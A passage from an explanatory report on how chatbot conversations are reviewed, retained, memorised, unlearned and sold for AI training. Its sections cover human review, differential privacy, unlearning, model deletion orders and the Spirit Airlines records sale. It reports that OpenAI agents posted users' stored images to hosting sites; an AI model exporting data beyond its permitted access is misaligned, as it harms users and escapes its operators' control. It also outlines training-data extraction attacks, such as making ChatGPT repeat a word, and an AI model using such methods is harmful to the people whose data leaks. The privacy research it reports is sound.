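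The strength of California's approach is that regulators can enforce a company's public promise without first resolving a technical argument about probabilities. A careful company would make that promise everywhere, but use the European test to decide how much to remove.

### Project Lily

On 14 September 2026 the news site 404 Media, which had seen leaked documents and real prompts, reported that OpenAI was using contractors to read users' chats in a programme known internally as Project Lily. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers. The material could include whole conversations, some with sensitive personal information.

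The documents show contractors teaching ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human, which are sensible aims. Users often rate flattery highly, but a paid reader with no stake in the conversation can mark it down.

The reviewers did not see usernames, and OpenAI said it tried to remove personal information beforehand, though it acknowledged that sensitive details could get through. But Constantin reports that reviewers could see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for before and where in the world they might live.

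That summary undoes much of the benefit of hiding the username. A question about ibuprofen might have come from any of thousands of people, but far fewer would also match a summary saying that the user lives in Dublin, cares for a father with kidney disease and is looking for a new job. A reviewer judging whether ChatGPT used its memory well may need the summary, but one checking an answer for flattery usually does not.

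Cox asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. The company didn't answer before publication, and afterwards pointed to a help page. In August 2026, before the story ran, OpenAI had already stated in its help article on consumer data that it might send "select portions of content" to service providers "for data annotation and safety purposes". People in the industry know that "annotation" often means a person reading and labelling text, but most users would not. One person who worked with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

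Two ChatGPT users then filed a proposed class action. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports their claim that OpenAI misled people about how private their conversations are, because outside companies review millions of them without users' consent. OpenAI can reply that its help pages mentioned human access, though the users can answer that a help page does little to correct the impression of privacy a chat window gives. The users may also have to overcome the clause in OpenAI's American terms that sends most disputes to individual arbitration. In Europe, a company must tell users about such recipients when it collects the chat.

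Other companies also use human reviewers, and they differ in how clearly they tell people:

- Google has a line in Gemini itself saying that humans review some saved chats, so users can see it without searching the help pages. It is the clearest of these disclosures.
- Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review to improve its models. It says that this covers users who switch the training setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. However, the switch was already on in the pop-up it showed existing users in 2025.
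- Meta's practice is known partly through the contract workers who described it to reporters.

A product team could solve most of this with one sentence above the text box saying that trained reviewers may read some chats. This notice would probably make some users more careful about what they write, which is a reason to include it.

### The 53 images

OpenAI's agents posted users' images from its stored training data to image-hosting sites. OpenAI disclosed 53 cases on 25 September 2026, and The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether this meant 53 images or 53 users, each of whom might have uploaded several. The links were not publicly listed, but Begeek's *Des images d’utilisateurs d’OpenAI publiées sans autorisation* (2026) points out that leaving a link unlisted is no substitute for restricting access.

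OpenAI called the posting an inappropriate use of the data and worked with the hosting companies to remove the images, most of which were gone by the time of the disclosure. It declined to tell Reuters whether the images showed real people or when they were posted, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices warned in the same report that cleaned data may still contain personal details.

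OpenAI had already cut the link between the images and the accounts, so it couldn't warn the people who had uploaded them. *ChatGPT用戶圖片為何外流？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that OpenAI did not explain to the photography site PetaPixel how it knew the images came from users.

If one of the images had been Ruth's photograph of the hospital letter, OpenAI could not have traced it to her account to warn the family. The missing link to her account would not have protected the patient's privacy, because anyone who opened the image could have read who the patient was.

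It is also unclear how well OpenAI removes personal information from pictures, as its published Privacy Filter works on text. A system for images would have to read printed and handwritten words, and recognise faces, number plates and the view from a window. A company that can't show that its system does this reliably should leave uploaded images out of its training data, or use only those that people have specifically offered.

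### Deciding who and what can open the store

The leak shows that access rules, which usually cover people such as engineers and reviewers, also have to cover software. Any program that works with training data can copy it elsewhere, so a company should give each program only the files its task requires and block it from sending them to outside sites.

The company should store the original chats separately from the cleaned copies. The few people who need the originals use them mainly to honour deletion requests and investigate abuse. Reviewers can work in a viewer that doesn't let them download or copy text, and that shows the user's memory summary only when the task depends on it. The company should log each time someone opens a chat and have somebody outside the training team read the logs, so that it is more likely to discover misuse before a journalist does.

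Good security reduces the chance of a leak but doesn't make the data anonymous. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute with strong protection still assumes that its data might eventually leak through a mistake or an attack. Encryption doesn't make the data anonymous either, because the institute must be able to decrypt it to use it.

Deleting the stored chats is more reliable than guarding them. The EDPB treats immediate anonymisation and deletion of the originals as a point in a company's favour in the balancing test for legitimate interests. Some training methods need the chats only for hours, as Cursor's did. A company that keeps them for five years should be able to name the later training run that will need them and explain why new chats would not work as well.

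## What a trained model keeps, and what withdrawal can undo

A company can erase Ruth's chat from storage, but this doesn't change a model already trained on it. The model may only have become slightly better at explaining blood tests, which harms nobody. But if it also kept her father's name and date of birth, deleting the chat is too late to protect him.

### Memorisation, extraction and membership

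People often confuse memorisation with extraction. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) describes a model as having memorised a piece of training data when its weights hold that piece in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the piece in its output. A model can hold text that nobody has managed to extract, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that the text is gone.

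Researchers usually count a passage as extracted only if the model reproduces at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, almost exactly. Cooper criticises a study of copyrighted books for counting matches of five words, because any model that writes good English might produce a phrase like "two cups on the table".

The 50-token rule works better for novels than for hospital letters. A date of birth is only a few tokens long, but a model that gives the correct one after a patient's name has already revealed private information. To rule out lucky guesses, testers have to compare the model's results on such short details with its results on similar details that weren't in its training data.

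With a membership test, an attacker tries to learn only whether a particular text was in the training set. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, use this score:

score = log Pr(text | model after training) − log Pr(text | model before training)

If training made one email 100,000 times more probable, but made similar emails from outside the training set only 100 times more probable, the first email was probably in the training set. Revealing that can itself be harmful if, for example, everyone in the set had used a debt-advice chatbot.

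*User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) describes how an attacker could use a few samples of a person's writing to infer whether that person's data was used in fine-tuning. The samples need not come from the training set. People whose writing was unusual or who contributed a large share of the data were among the easiest to detect.

In the best-known extraction of training data from a commercial chatbot, researchers in 2023 asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and began to output training text, and the researchers recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200. They identified the passages by matching them with public web text, so the experiment did not show whether the model had memorised anyone's chats.

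### Planting secrets to find leaks

A developer can check for memorisation by planting invented secrets, known as canaries, in the training data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes a typical design. The researchers take records containing an email address or phone number, cut each one off just before that detail, and train the model to supply it. They plant 800 such examples, some more often than others, and hold out another 1,000 for comparison. If a model completed 5% of the planted examples and 1% of the others, training on the planted examples would explain about four of the five percentage points.

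Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose internal mail is public. They planted 3,000 invented emails as canaries and held back 3,000 more. In one test, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of an email and checked whether it could write the next ten. They recommend planting canaries in the same training run that produces the released model, since a separate test model might behave differently.

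Developers can also detect memories too weak to appear in an answer. If the secret is a four-digit code, they rank all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gives them. A standard measure, exposure, is calculated as:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true code)

A code ranked first has an exposure of 13.29, the maximum. A code ranked 100th has an exposure of 6.64, and one ranked in the middle, as expected by chance, has an exposure of about 1.

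If a developer plants 1,000 secrets in the training data and recovers none from the model, up to about 0.3% of chats could still be recoverable, or 30,000 out of 10 million. This limit holds only for chats that resemble the planted secrets.

### The closest experiments to training on chats

In experiments from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (*Unmasking the Secret Code*, 2026) trained an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, to classify bank customers' questions. They planted 64 examples with an invented customer's name and a four-digit code, which the model had to repeat in its answer. In some runs the code also appeared in the customer's message, and in others the researchers redacted it there. They then tested every model with the code hidden.

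Median exposure stayed below 1.2, close to chance, even after 64 repetitions when the message contained the code during training, but it reached the maximum within 16 repetitions when the code was missing. A model learns to copy a code that appears in the message, so it doesn't need to memorize it. When the code is missing, the model can give the right answer only by learning which code belongs to which customer.

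When a company masks personal details in chats, its filter may remove a patient number from Ruth's message but miss it in the chatbot's answer. This recreates the condition that caused the most memorisation. Such mismatches are likely because filters are sensitive to nearby words. A company should mask a detail on both sides of the conversation or discard the exchange.

The same pattern appeared in images. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on screenshots containing longer codes. Median exposure was only 1.39 after 128 repetitions when the code was visible in training, but it reached the maximum after four repetitions when the code was masked.

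Other details of training changed the results almost as much. Codes that appeared eight times in GPT-OSS-20B's training had a median exposure of 3.68 if they appeared in the first fifth of training and 13.29 if they appeared in the last fifth. But when the researchers made the weight updates smaller towards the end, as developers often do, the pattern reversed, and the median was 8.76 for early codes and 1.32 for late ones. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 by themselves and 13.29 when the training data also included codes repeated more often. A developer that tests only one arrangement could easily get a reassuringly low result by accident.

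Repetition is common in real chats. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish 200 emails may paste the same signature, with her phone number, into all of them. Removing duplicate conversations wouldn't remove the repeated signatures, because each email is different.

This kind of fine-tuning trains the model to predict the answers rather than the user's messages, but the messages still influence what it learns. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) treats details that appear only in the input, such as a name in a medical question, as a separate and little-studied risk. A summary of the conversation can also be sensitive. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) studies booking assistants that turn a conversation into a short record of what the user wants, such as an expensive Chinese restaurant in the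 north of town. It counts a record as memorised if the model can complete it without seeing the conversation.

Models can also reproduce real fine-tuning data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted the open model OLMo 2 with only the markers that open a user's turn. The model wrote questions and answers, some of them nearly identical to its fine-tuning examples. Comparing the meaning found at least ten times as many of these matches as comparing the wording.

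Of the public tests, this comes closest to a test on real chats, because OLMo 2's fine-tuning data includes WildChat conversations. However, the matches that Barbero and colleagues highlight are maths problems. The method also requires control over the markers around a prompt, which users of commercial chatbots don't normally have.

The risk may depend on how the company uses a chat. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 study which found that text memorised in fine-tuning usually survived later training on human preferences, but found little sign that models memorised the data used to train the reward model or for reinforcement learning. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) examines these stages in coding assistants, where a leak could expose a user's code. However, Barbero and colleagues found that another open model could reproduce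 questions from reinforcement learning word for word. Training a reward model on Ruth's chat is therefore probably safer than fine-tuning a chatbot on it, but the evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed.

Later training can also make a model reveal more of the private data it has already memorized. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, asked models for 200 real Enron email addresses, leaving out any that followed an obvious pattern. They then trained the models on 1,052 factual questions that contained no personal data. The share of addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 could supply within ten attempts rose from 15.5% to 37.0%, while its refusal rate stayed at 8.78%. None of the models recovered any of 100 invented addresses, so they were not just guessing more. The real addresses came from pre-training rather than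 chats, but a developer that trains on chats also has to test for leaks again after every later round of training.

No public test shows whether a commercial chatbot trained on its users' conversations can reproduce them. Outsiders could plant codes in their own chats and check whether the next model repeats them, but if it doesn't, the company might not have trained on those chats. The developer knows which chats it used, so it could run a proper test. Until a developer publishes such results, there is little evidence that these models do or don't remember chats.

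### A limit on what training can reveal

Differential privacy sets a limit before training instead of looking for leaks afterwards. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for any set of possible results S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose D contains Ruth's chat and D′ does not. The formula limits how much her chat can raise the probability of any result. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

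To train this way, engineers calculate how each example would change the weights, cap the size of that change, and add random noise to the total for each batch. The noise hides the effect of any one example, but the model can still learn a pattern that appears in thousands of them.

The guarantee depends heavily on what counts as a record. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) notes that earlier work commonly protected each text separately, which gives less protection to people who contribute many. If ε is 0.1 per chat and δ is 0, the guarantee for someone with 200 chats weakens to ε = 200 × 0.1 = 20. The table shows what this means for an attacker who starts 50% sure that the person's chats are in the training set.

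| Chats from one person | ε for that person | Most that a result's probability can grow | Most that the attacker's 50% can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.72 times | 73.1% |
| 200 | 20 | 485 million times | Almost 100% |

At ε = 20, the guarantee is now too weak to be useful, though that doesn't mean the model will leak the chats. A company can strengthen the guarantee by using at most ten chats from each person, or by adding enough noise to protect a user's whole history. Neither method fully protects Ruth's father, because if three relatives each ask about him from their own accounts, a guarantee of ε = 1 per user becomes ε = 3 for him.

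### What private training costs

Google's VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, shows the drawbacks of training privately from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. That guarantee does not apply per person or even per document, because a document could enter the training data up to seven times. For a short document that appeared seven times, ε could be 14.

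In a test on about a million training samples, Google found no memorisation in VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, while every comparable Gemma model trained without it showed some memorisation. But VaultGemma scored 11.24% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, against 39.75% for the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size. Google estimates that VaultGemma is about as useful overall as non-private models from five years earlier.

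Private training also makes models less accurate. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim. On science topics, 39.5% of claims from the privately trained VaultGemma were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. The noise added during private training spreads probability over more next words, including wrong ones, so the model tends to fill gaps in its knowledge with false statements.

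Their fine-tuning results are more relevant to chats. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an older open model, on new Wikipedia articles. Its accuracy on recent AI topics was 32.9% before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 31.6% after private fine-tuning with ε = 8, so private training taught it nothing measurable about those topics. In a smaller experiment with invented facts, GPT-2 learned none of them at ε = 13 or below, even when each fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data.

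This failure is partly what the guarantee is for, because the method can't distinguish a patient's diagnosis from an obscure fact about a drug if both appear only a few times. It is better suited to teaching common habits, such as explaining blood tests in plain words, than rare facts. Ramesh and colleagues also found that private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage GPT-J's existing knowledge. A company could therefore pre-train a model normally and use differential privacy only when training on chats. This would not protect personal data in the web pages used for pre-training, but those pages don't include Ruth's chat.

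### One refusal, followed through time

Suppose a provider erases deleted chats after 30 days. Ruth leaves the training setting on when she uploads the letter, then changes her mind.

| Date | What happens | Effect on Ruth's chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Ruth uploads the letter | The company may use the chat for training |
| 1 April | The company starts training model A | The chat is in the training set |
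| 10 April | Ruth turns training off | Her new chats stay out; training of model A continues |
| 12 April | She deletes the chat | It disappears from her history |
| 12 May | The deletion period ends | The main copy goes, but a de-identified copy may remain |
| 1 June | The company releases model A | The model has trained on the chat |
| 1 September | Training of model B starts | The chat stays out only if the company removed its training copy |

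Anthropic tells users that turning the setting off does not remove their data from models it has already trained or from training already under way. The provider in the example could do better by checking throughout training whether users have opted out. If training for model A had not reached Ruth's chat by 10 April, engineers could leave the chat out without starting again.

Model B could inherit something from the chat even if the chat isn't in its own training set. The company might start from model A's weights, or train model B on text that model A wrote. Mitchell and colleagues tested the second possibility by having their fine-tuned model write 100,000 new emails and training another model on them. They could still detect planted emails through the second model and reconstruct some of the text. The synthetic emails revealed much less than the original model did, but they were not safe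 to treat as anonymous. A company that promises to leave withdrawn chats out of future models should therefore record which models and datasets came from which.

### When a court stops deletion

In its copyright case against OpenAI, the New York Times wanted evidence of how people use ChatGPT to access its articles. On 13 May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats, including those that users had asked it to erase. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention.

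OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises, but a second judge upheld it in June. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the chats it had already saved. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million de-identified chats, written by people who were not parties to the case.

An order like this, known as a litigation hold, doesn't give the company permission to train on the chats it preserves. The company should move them to separate storage, limit access to the people handling the case, and tell users that their deletion date no longer applies. Zero data retention protects people better than a short retention period here, because a company can't preserve a chat it never stored.

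### Retraining without the withdrawn data

The surest way to make a model unlearn a chat is to retrain it from scratch without that chat. This is called exact unlearning because the new model was never trained on the chat, but repeating a large training run for every request would be far too expensive.

*Machine Unlearning* (2019), by Bourtoule and colleagues, proposes a method that requires less computation. Engineers split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers. With 20 equal parts, removing one chat means retraining only the model trained on it, using 5% of the data.

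The saving disappears when many people withdraw at once. If 100 deletions fall at random across the 20 parts, the chance that they all miss a particular part is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. On average they affect 19.9 parts, so the company has to retrain nearly everything. Ten deletions would affect about eight parts on average.

Engineers can reduce this problem by keeping each person's chats together. If they scattered Ruth's 200 chats at random, her withdrawal would almost certainly affect all 20 parts, but if they kept her chats in one part, it would affect only that part. They could also collect withdrawal requests and retrain once a month. The drawback of splitting the data is that each model learns from only a twentieth of it, and the company has to run 20 models.

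For most developers, the practical way to achieve exact unlearning is to train the next model without withdrawn chats and retire the old one. The company should then publish the old model's retirement date, because people who withdraw have no other way of knowing how long it will stay in use.

### When forgotten text comes back

Approximate unlearning changes the existing model instead. In a common version, engineers adjust the weights to make the unwanted text less probable, while also training the model on other text to preserve its general abilities. This takes much less computation than retraining, but the model may still contain the information and only be less likely to output it.

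Two studies from 2024 show how easily removed knowledge can return. In one, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness. The models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. When the researchers stored the weights less precisely, at four bits each, as developers often do to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding undid much of it.

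In *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned LLMs Through Targeted Relearning Attacks*, Hu and colleagues took a model that had supposedly unlearned the Harry Potter books and trained it a little more on general information about the series. The model again reproduced passages from the novels. Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiment with email addresses suggests that ordinary product updates could have a similar effect, though they did not test models that had gone through unlearning.

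Another drawback of approximate unlearning for private chats is that engineers need a copy of the hospital letter to make a model forget it, so a company that has already deleted the letter may be unable to do this. A filter that blocks a name in the chatbot's answers also requires the company to keep that name. Such a filter is still useful as an emergency measure when a model is repeating someone's details, but it doesn't remove anything from the weights.

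### Models with removable parts

Some researchers design models so that data owners can later withdraw their data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model trained on public data. Each data owner trains an extra module on its own data without changing the public model, and a component called a router selects which modules to use for each token. When an owner withdraws, engineers remove its module and its router entry, so no remaining part of the model has been trained on that owner's data.

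The modules raised the model's average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. When Shi and colleagues removed the module trained on news, the model got worse at writing news, but its other abilities hardly changed.

Modules can still leak training data while they are in use. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 documents from the maths data and ten attempts to continue each one. They recovered 1.6% of the documents from a model trained entirely on that data and 0.7% from FlexOlmo with the maths module. The figure was 0.1% for a model not trained on the data, because some of the texts were predictable. Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for owners with sensitive data.

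This design works for a hospital or newspaper that contributes a large collection, but a chatbot provider can't train a useful module for each of its 100 million users. It could instead put everything it learns from chats into one module. If a court later ruled that the provider had no right to train on the chats, it could remove that module and keep the rest of the model. Individual withdrawals would still require retraining the module, which would cost much less than retraining the whole model. The approach fails if the provider has already used the complete model's answers to train another model.

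### Orders to delete a model

European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but it is unclear when that right applies to a model's weights. Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. A provider that has never tested its model for memorisation will find this hard to show. The opinion also says that authorities may order a company that developed a model unlawfully to erase the training data or even the model.

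American regulators have ordered companies to delete models. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used some of its customers' photos to develop face recognition. The FTC alleged that the company misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos, the face data it extracted without consent, and any face recognition models it developed with users' photos or videos.

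The argument for such orders is that a company shouldn't keep the benefit of data it had no right to use. If Everalbum had only had to delete the photos, it could have gone on selling the models it had trained on them. A fine might not solve this either, since a company could treat it as the price of the data.

In 2025, King and colleagues counted three companies that the FTC had required to delete both personal data and algorithms, but found no such action against a large language model developer. Deleting a large chatbot would be much harsher than deleting Everalbum's models, because the chatbot also contains what it learned from lawful data, and millions of people may depend on it. A regulator could instead order the developer to erase the chats, leave them out of its next model and withdraw the old one by a fixed date. If the developer had kept chats in a separate module, the regulator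 could order it to delete only that module.

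## Buying, selling and inheriting conversation records

A developer that buys conversations may also have to delete a model, and it is less able to judge that risk. It never dealt with the people who wrote the messages, so it depends on what the seller promised them. Most of these contracts are private, but in 2026 the bankruptcies of Spirit Airlines and the chatbot company Character.ai put two of them into public court files.

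### What conversations sell for

Public posts are the easiest conversations to license. Google reportedly pays the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for them (PPC Land, 2026), and Reddit has booked $36 million of licensing revenue in one quarter. Anyone can read the posts for free, so licensees mainly pay for a steady supply in a convenient form and a lower risk of a lawsuit. Reddit's users don't get a share of the money, but they did write their posts for the public.

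Records of people at work are harder to find. A web page may contain a finished report, but rarely the emails, drafts and corrections that led to it. Training-data firms such as Mercor and micro1, which both tried to buy Spirit's records, supply AI developers with such material. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and the data firm Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs, after removing anything confidential. That work may belong to a former employer that isn't a party to the arrangement.

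Some apps pay people for their conversations. In September 2025 Neon was paying Americans to let it record their phone calls and selling the recordings to AI companies. It offered 30 cents a minute for calls to other Neon users. Neon said that it recorded only its own user's side if the other person didn't have the app, though one side of a conversation can still reveal a lot about the other person. The app went offline that month, after TechCrunch found that users could access other people's recordings and transcripts.

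Other software collects people's chats, which are then sold without their knowledge. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension with more than six million users, was copying users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. Its owner shared the conversations with an affiliated data broker for marketing analysis. The privacy policy mentioned this, but people had installed the extension to protect their privacy. A developer that buys chats from a broker could therefore receive conversations from people who had turned off training in the chatbot itself.

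### How a bankruptcy court sells data

An American company in Chapter 11 bankruptcy keeps running its business under a court's supervision while it reorganises or sells what it owns. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets it sell assets outside the normal course of business if a judge approves. The company often starts by signing a contract with one bidder, called a stalking horse, whose offer sets the minimum price. It then invites higher offers, holds an auction, and names a winner and a backup. People affected by the sale can object before the judge decides.

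The buyer normally receives the assets "free and clear", which means the seller's creditors can't pursue the buyer for the seller's debts. The seller's main duty is to raise money for those creditors. Users may care a great deal about who gets their chats, but most aren't creditors because the seller doesn't owe them money.

Congress added a privacy rule to bankruptcy law in 2005, after a dispute over the online toy shop Toysmart. The shop had promised never to share its customers' details, but it offered its customer list for sale when it failed in 2000. The FTC sued, then agreed to let Toysmart sell the list only with the whole website, and only to a buyer in a related business that would keep the promise. A subsidiary of Disney, which owned most of Toysmart, eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

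The rule applies if a company told customers that it would not pass their personally identifiable information to outsiders, and if that policy was still in force on the day it filed for bankruptcy. The company may then sell the information only if:

- the sale is consistent with the policy; or
- a judge approves it after a hearing and the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, having considered the circumstances, and nobody has shown that the sale would break another law.

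Section 332 requires the United States Trustee, a Justice Department official, to appoint an independent ombudsman at least seven days before the hearing. The ombudsman can tell the judge what the privacy policy promised, how much privacy customers would lose or gain, and which alternatives would do less harm, but the judge can reject this advice.

The rule may not apply if the company's policy already allows transfers when the business is sold. Because the rule depends on the policy in effect on the filing date, a company could also avoid it by weakening its promise a month earlier, although the FTC might then treat the change as deceptive.

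The definition of personally identifiable information leaves further gaps. It covers mainly names, contact details, social security numbers and card numbers that a person gives a company to get something for personal or household use, along with other details that would identify the person or let someone contact them. Employees writing work emails aren't getting a household product, so the definition doesn't cover their messages. It also fits Ruth's father poorly, since he gave the chatbot company nothing.

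### What Spirit put up for sale

Spirit Airlines filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in August 2025 and stopped flying in May 2026. On 14 August 2026 it auctioned its internal records. Google won with a $10 million bid, and Mercor became the backup bidder at $7.5 million. Google planned to use the records to improve its products and AI models, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026).

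The August contract listed in detail what Google would receive. The next table compares that list with the terms Google accepted in November.

| Records | August contract | November terms |
|---|---|---|
| Staff emails (100 million) and Microsoft Teams records (500 million) | Included | Mostly included |
| Source code (about 30 million lines), with programmers' review comments | Included | Included |
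| Payroll records (3.4 million) | Included | Excluded |
| Medical files, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary records | No clear protection | Excluded |
| Customer profiles (97.5 million) | Excluded | Excluded |
| Customer chats (15.8 million sessions) and call recordings (30.9 million) | Excluded | Excluded |

Some customer data was less clearly excluded. The August list marked customer profiles "Not Included", but it included 190 million "passenger name records" under revenue data. Airlines use that term for bookings, which normally contain the traveller's name, so travellers' privacy depended heavily on how well someone removed personal details from those records.

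Google paid Spirit $10 million for emails, Teams records, code, fares, maintenance records and much else. If the whole price had been for the emails and Teams records, it would have come to about 1.7 cents each, so the true figure is lower. Reddit's posts bring in six times the $10 million every year, although they are far less private. Spirit was closing down and had to sell quickly, so its price is a poor guide to what such records are worth to a developer.

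One commenter quoted by PPC Land estimated that the records were worth three to five times what Google paid, because a data firm could sell copies to several AI labs. The next offer, which micro1 made in early September, was well below that at $12.5 million, or 25% more than Google's. It also included roughly 16 million customer chat sessions that Google's deal left out, so the two bids were not for quite the same records. The Next Web pointed out that courts rarely reopen a closed auction.

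### Why links make records useful and risky

The contract required whoever cleaned the data to preserve "referential integrity", which means keeping the connections between records. If the cleaning software replaces a mechanic's name with the code 7341 in one email, it has to use 7341 for him everywhere else.

Much of the records' value for training comes from these links. Suppose a mechanic reports a faulty part on Teams, a manager orders a replacement by email, the maintenance system logs its arrival, and a planner moves the crew to another aircraft. The links let a developer combine these four otherwise unrelated records into one example of how a company solves a problem, and test whether an AI agent could do the same. Airways' *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* notes that linked records could help Google build tools that draw on several systems to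 work out how a team handled a task.

The same links make people easier to identify. Spirit's list included crew schedules and put its crew at 4,600 people. Suppose each flight has a crew of six, and a flight attendant has posted online about two flights several months apart. The schedule for the first flight narrows 4,600 codes to six. If Spirit had assigned crews at random, the chance that any of her five colleagues also worked on the second flight would be about 5 × 5/4,599, or 0.5%. Real crews share bases and routes, so the chance is higher, but a third flight would usually be enough to identify her code. Anyone who knows her code can find every message she wrote.

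An engineer could reduce this risk by giving everyone a new code each month. Identifying the flight attendant in March would then reveal only her messages from March. But a model couldn't follow a project that lasted longer than a month. Removing the crew schedules would also help, but they are one of the things that make an airline's records unusual.

Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), both lawyers at the privacy group EPIC, add in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* that an AI system could combine the records with public information to infer things about employees. The messages might reveal health problems, religion or plans to organise against management.

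Google told Fortune (2026) that it would "not receive any personal information from this dataset". Alan Chapell, a privacy lawyer quoted by PPC Land, found this hard to reconcile with Google's position in two competition cases. In those cases, Google has resisted sharing search data with rivals because, in Chapell's words, anonymising it is "all but impossible". It isn't obvious that work emails are easier to anonymise than search queries.

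### Who checked the cleaning

*Spirit Airlines data* (Constantin 2026) points out that under the August contract, Google could choose the firm that removed personal details and paid for the work. Google had some reason to want the details removed thoroughly, since personal data could cause it legal trouble later. But it also wanted useful records, and the firm had to certify its work to Google's satisfaction. micro1 tried to exploit this weakness by proposing an ombudsman chosen by Spirit's advisers.

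The contract also promised to protect "consumers" but did not mention employees. The term is ambiguous because the contract borrowed its standard from a California law that defines a consumer as any resident of the state, including an employee. But Spirit had employees in many other states, and a contract that covers their tax forms and time cards should mention them.

An ombudsman represented Spirit's customers. She found that Spirit and Google had taken "consequential steps" to protect consumers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*, and recommended approving the sale. But EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026) reports that her review did not assess the risks to employees or third parties. The review therefore covered customers, whose records Google had mostly agreed to leave out, but not the people who had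 written the 600 million messages.

The Association of Flight Attendants objected to the sale, and EPIC and the law professor Seema Patel filed a court brief in support. Members of Congress wrote to both companies on 8 October (Office of Representative Hoyle, 2026). They observed that Spirit had collected far more private information about its employees than about its customers, although customers have more protection. They asked the companies to leave out employee data where possible, agree with the workers on how to clean the data, and limit what later recipients could do with the records.

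### How the Spirit sale ended

Google and the unions reached an agreement on 9 November. *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data* (Vasile, 2026) reports that Google gave up medical files, drug and alcohol tests, performance reviews, payroll data and grievance filings, but kept most of what it had wanted. The data cleaning would have to meet a higher standard than Spirit had planned.

An independent assessor, chosen jointly with the flight attendants' union, must review the cleaned data. According to Airways, the assessor has to examine the risk of identification before the cleaning firm can certify the data. This is much better than letting the buyer's contractor approve its own work. Google also may not try to identify anyone.

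Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November. According to a court filing quoted in Smalley (2026), *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, the procedures for preparing the data comply with data protection law. On 18 November EconoTimes reported that the written order and confirmation of the transfer were still pending. The union's withdrawal was conditional on an order that kept the protections it had negotiated.

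That condition matters because, as Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji pointed out, Spirit's employees were not parties to the original contract and so couldn't have enforced Google's promise not to identify them. A court order gives the union firmer protection. It does less for people who had no union to negotiate for them, such as office staff, contractors, or a supplier who once emailed Spirit about an illness in the family.

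Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy start-up, told Smalley that the danger grows each time someone copies, licenses or steals such a dataset. The August contract let Google pass the cleaned records to others if they accepted the same promise. It did not limit how many companies could receive the records or require Google to disclose which ones did.

### Character.ai sells its chats with the app

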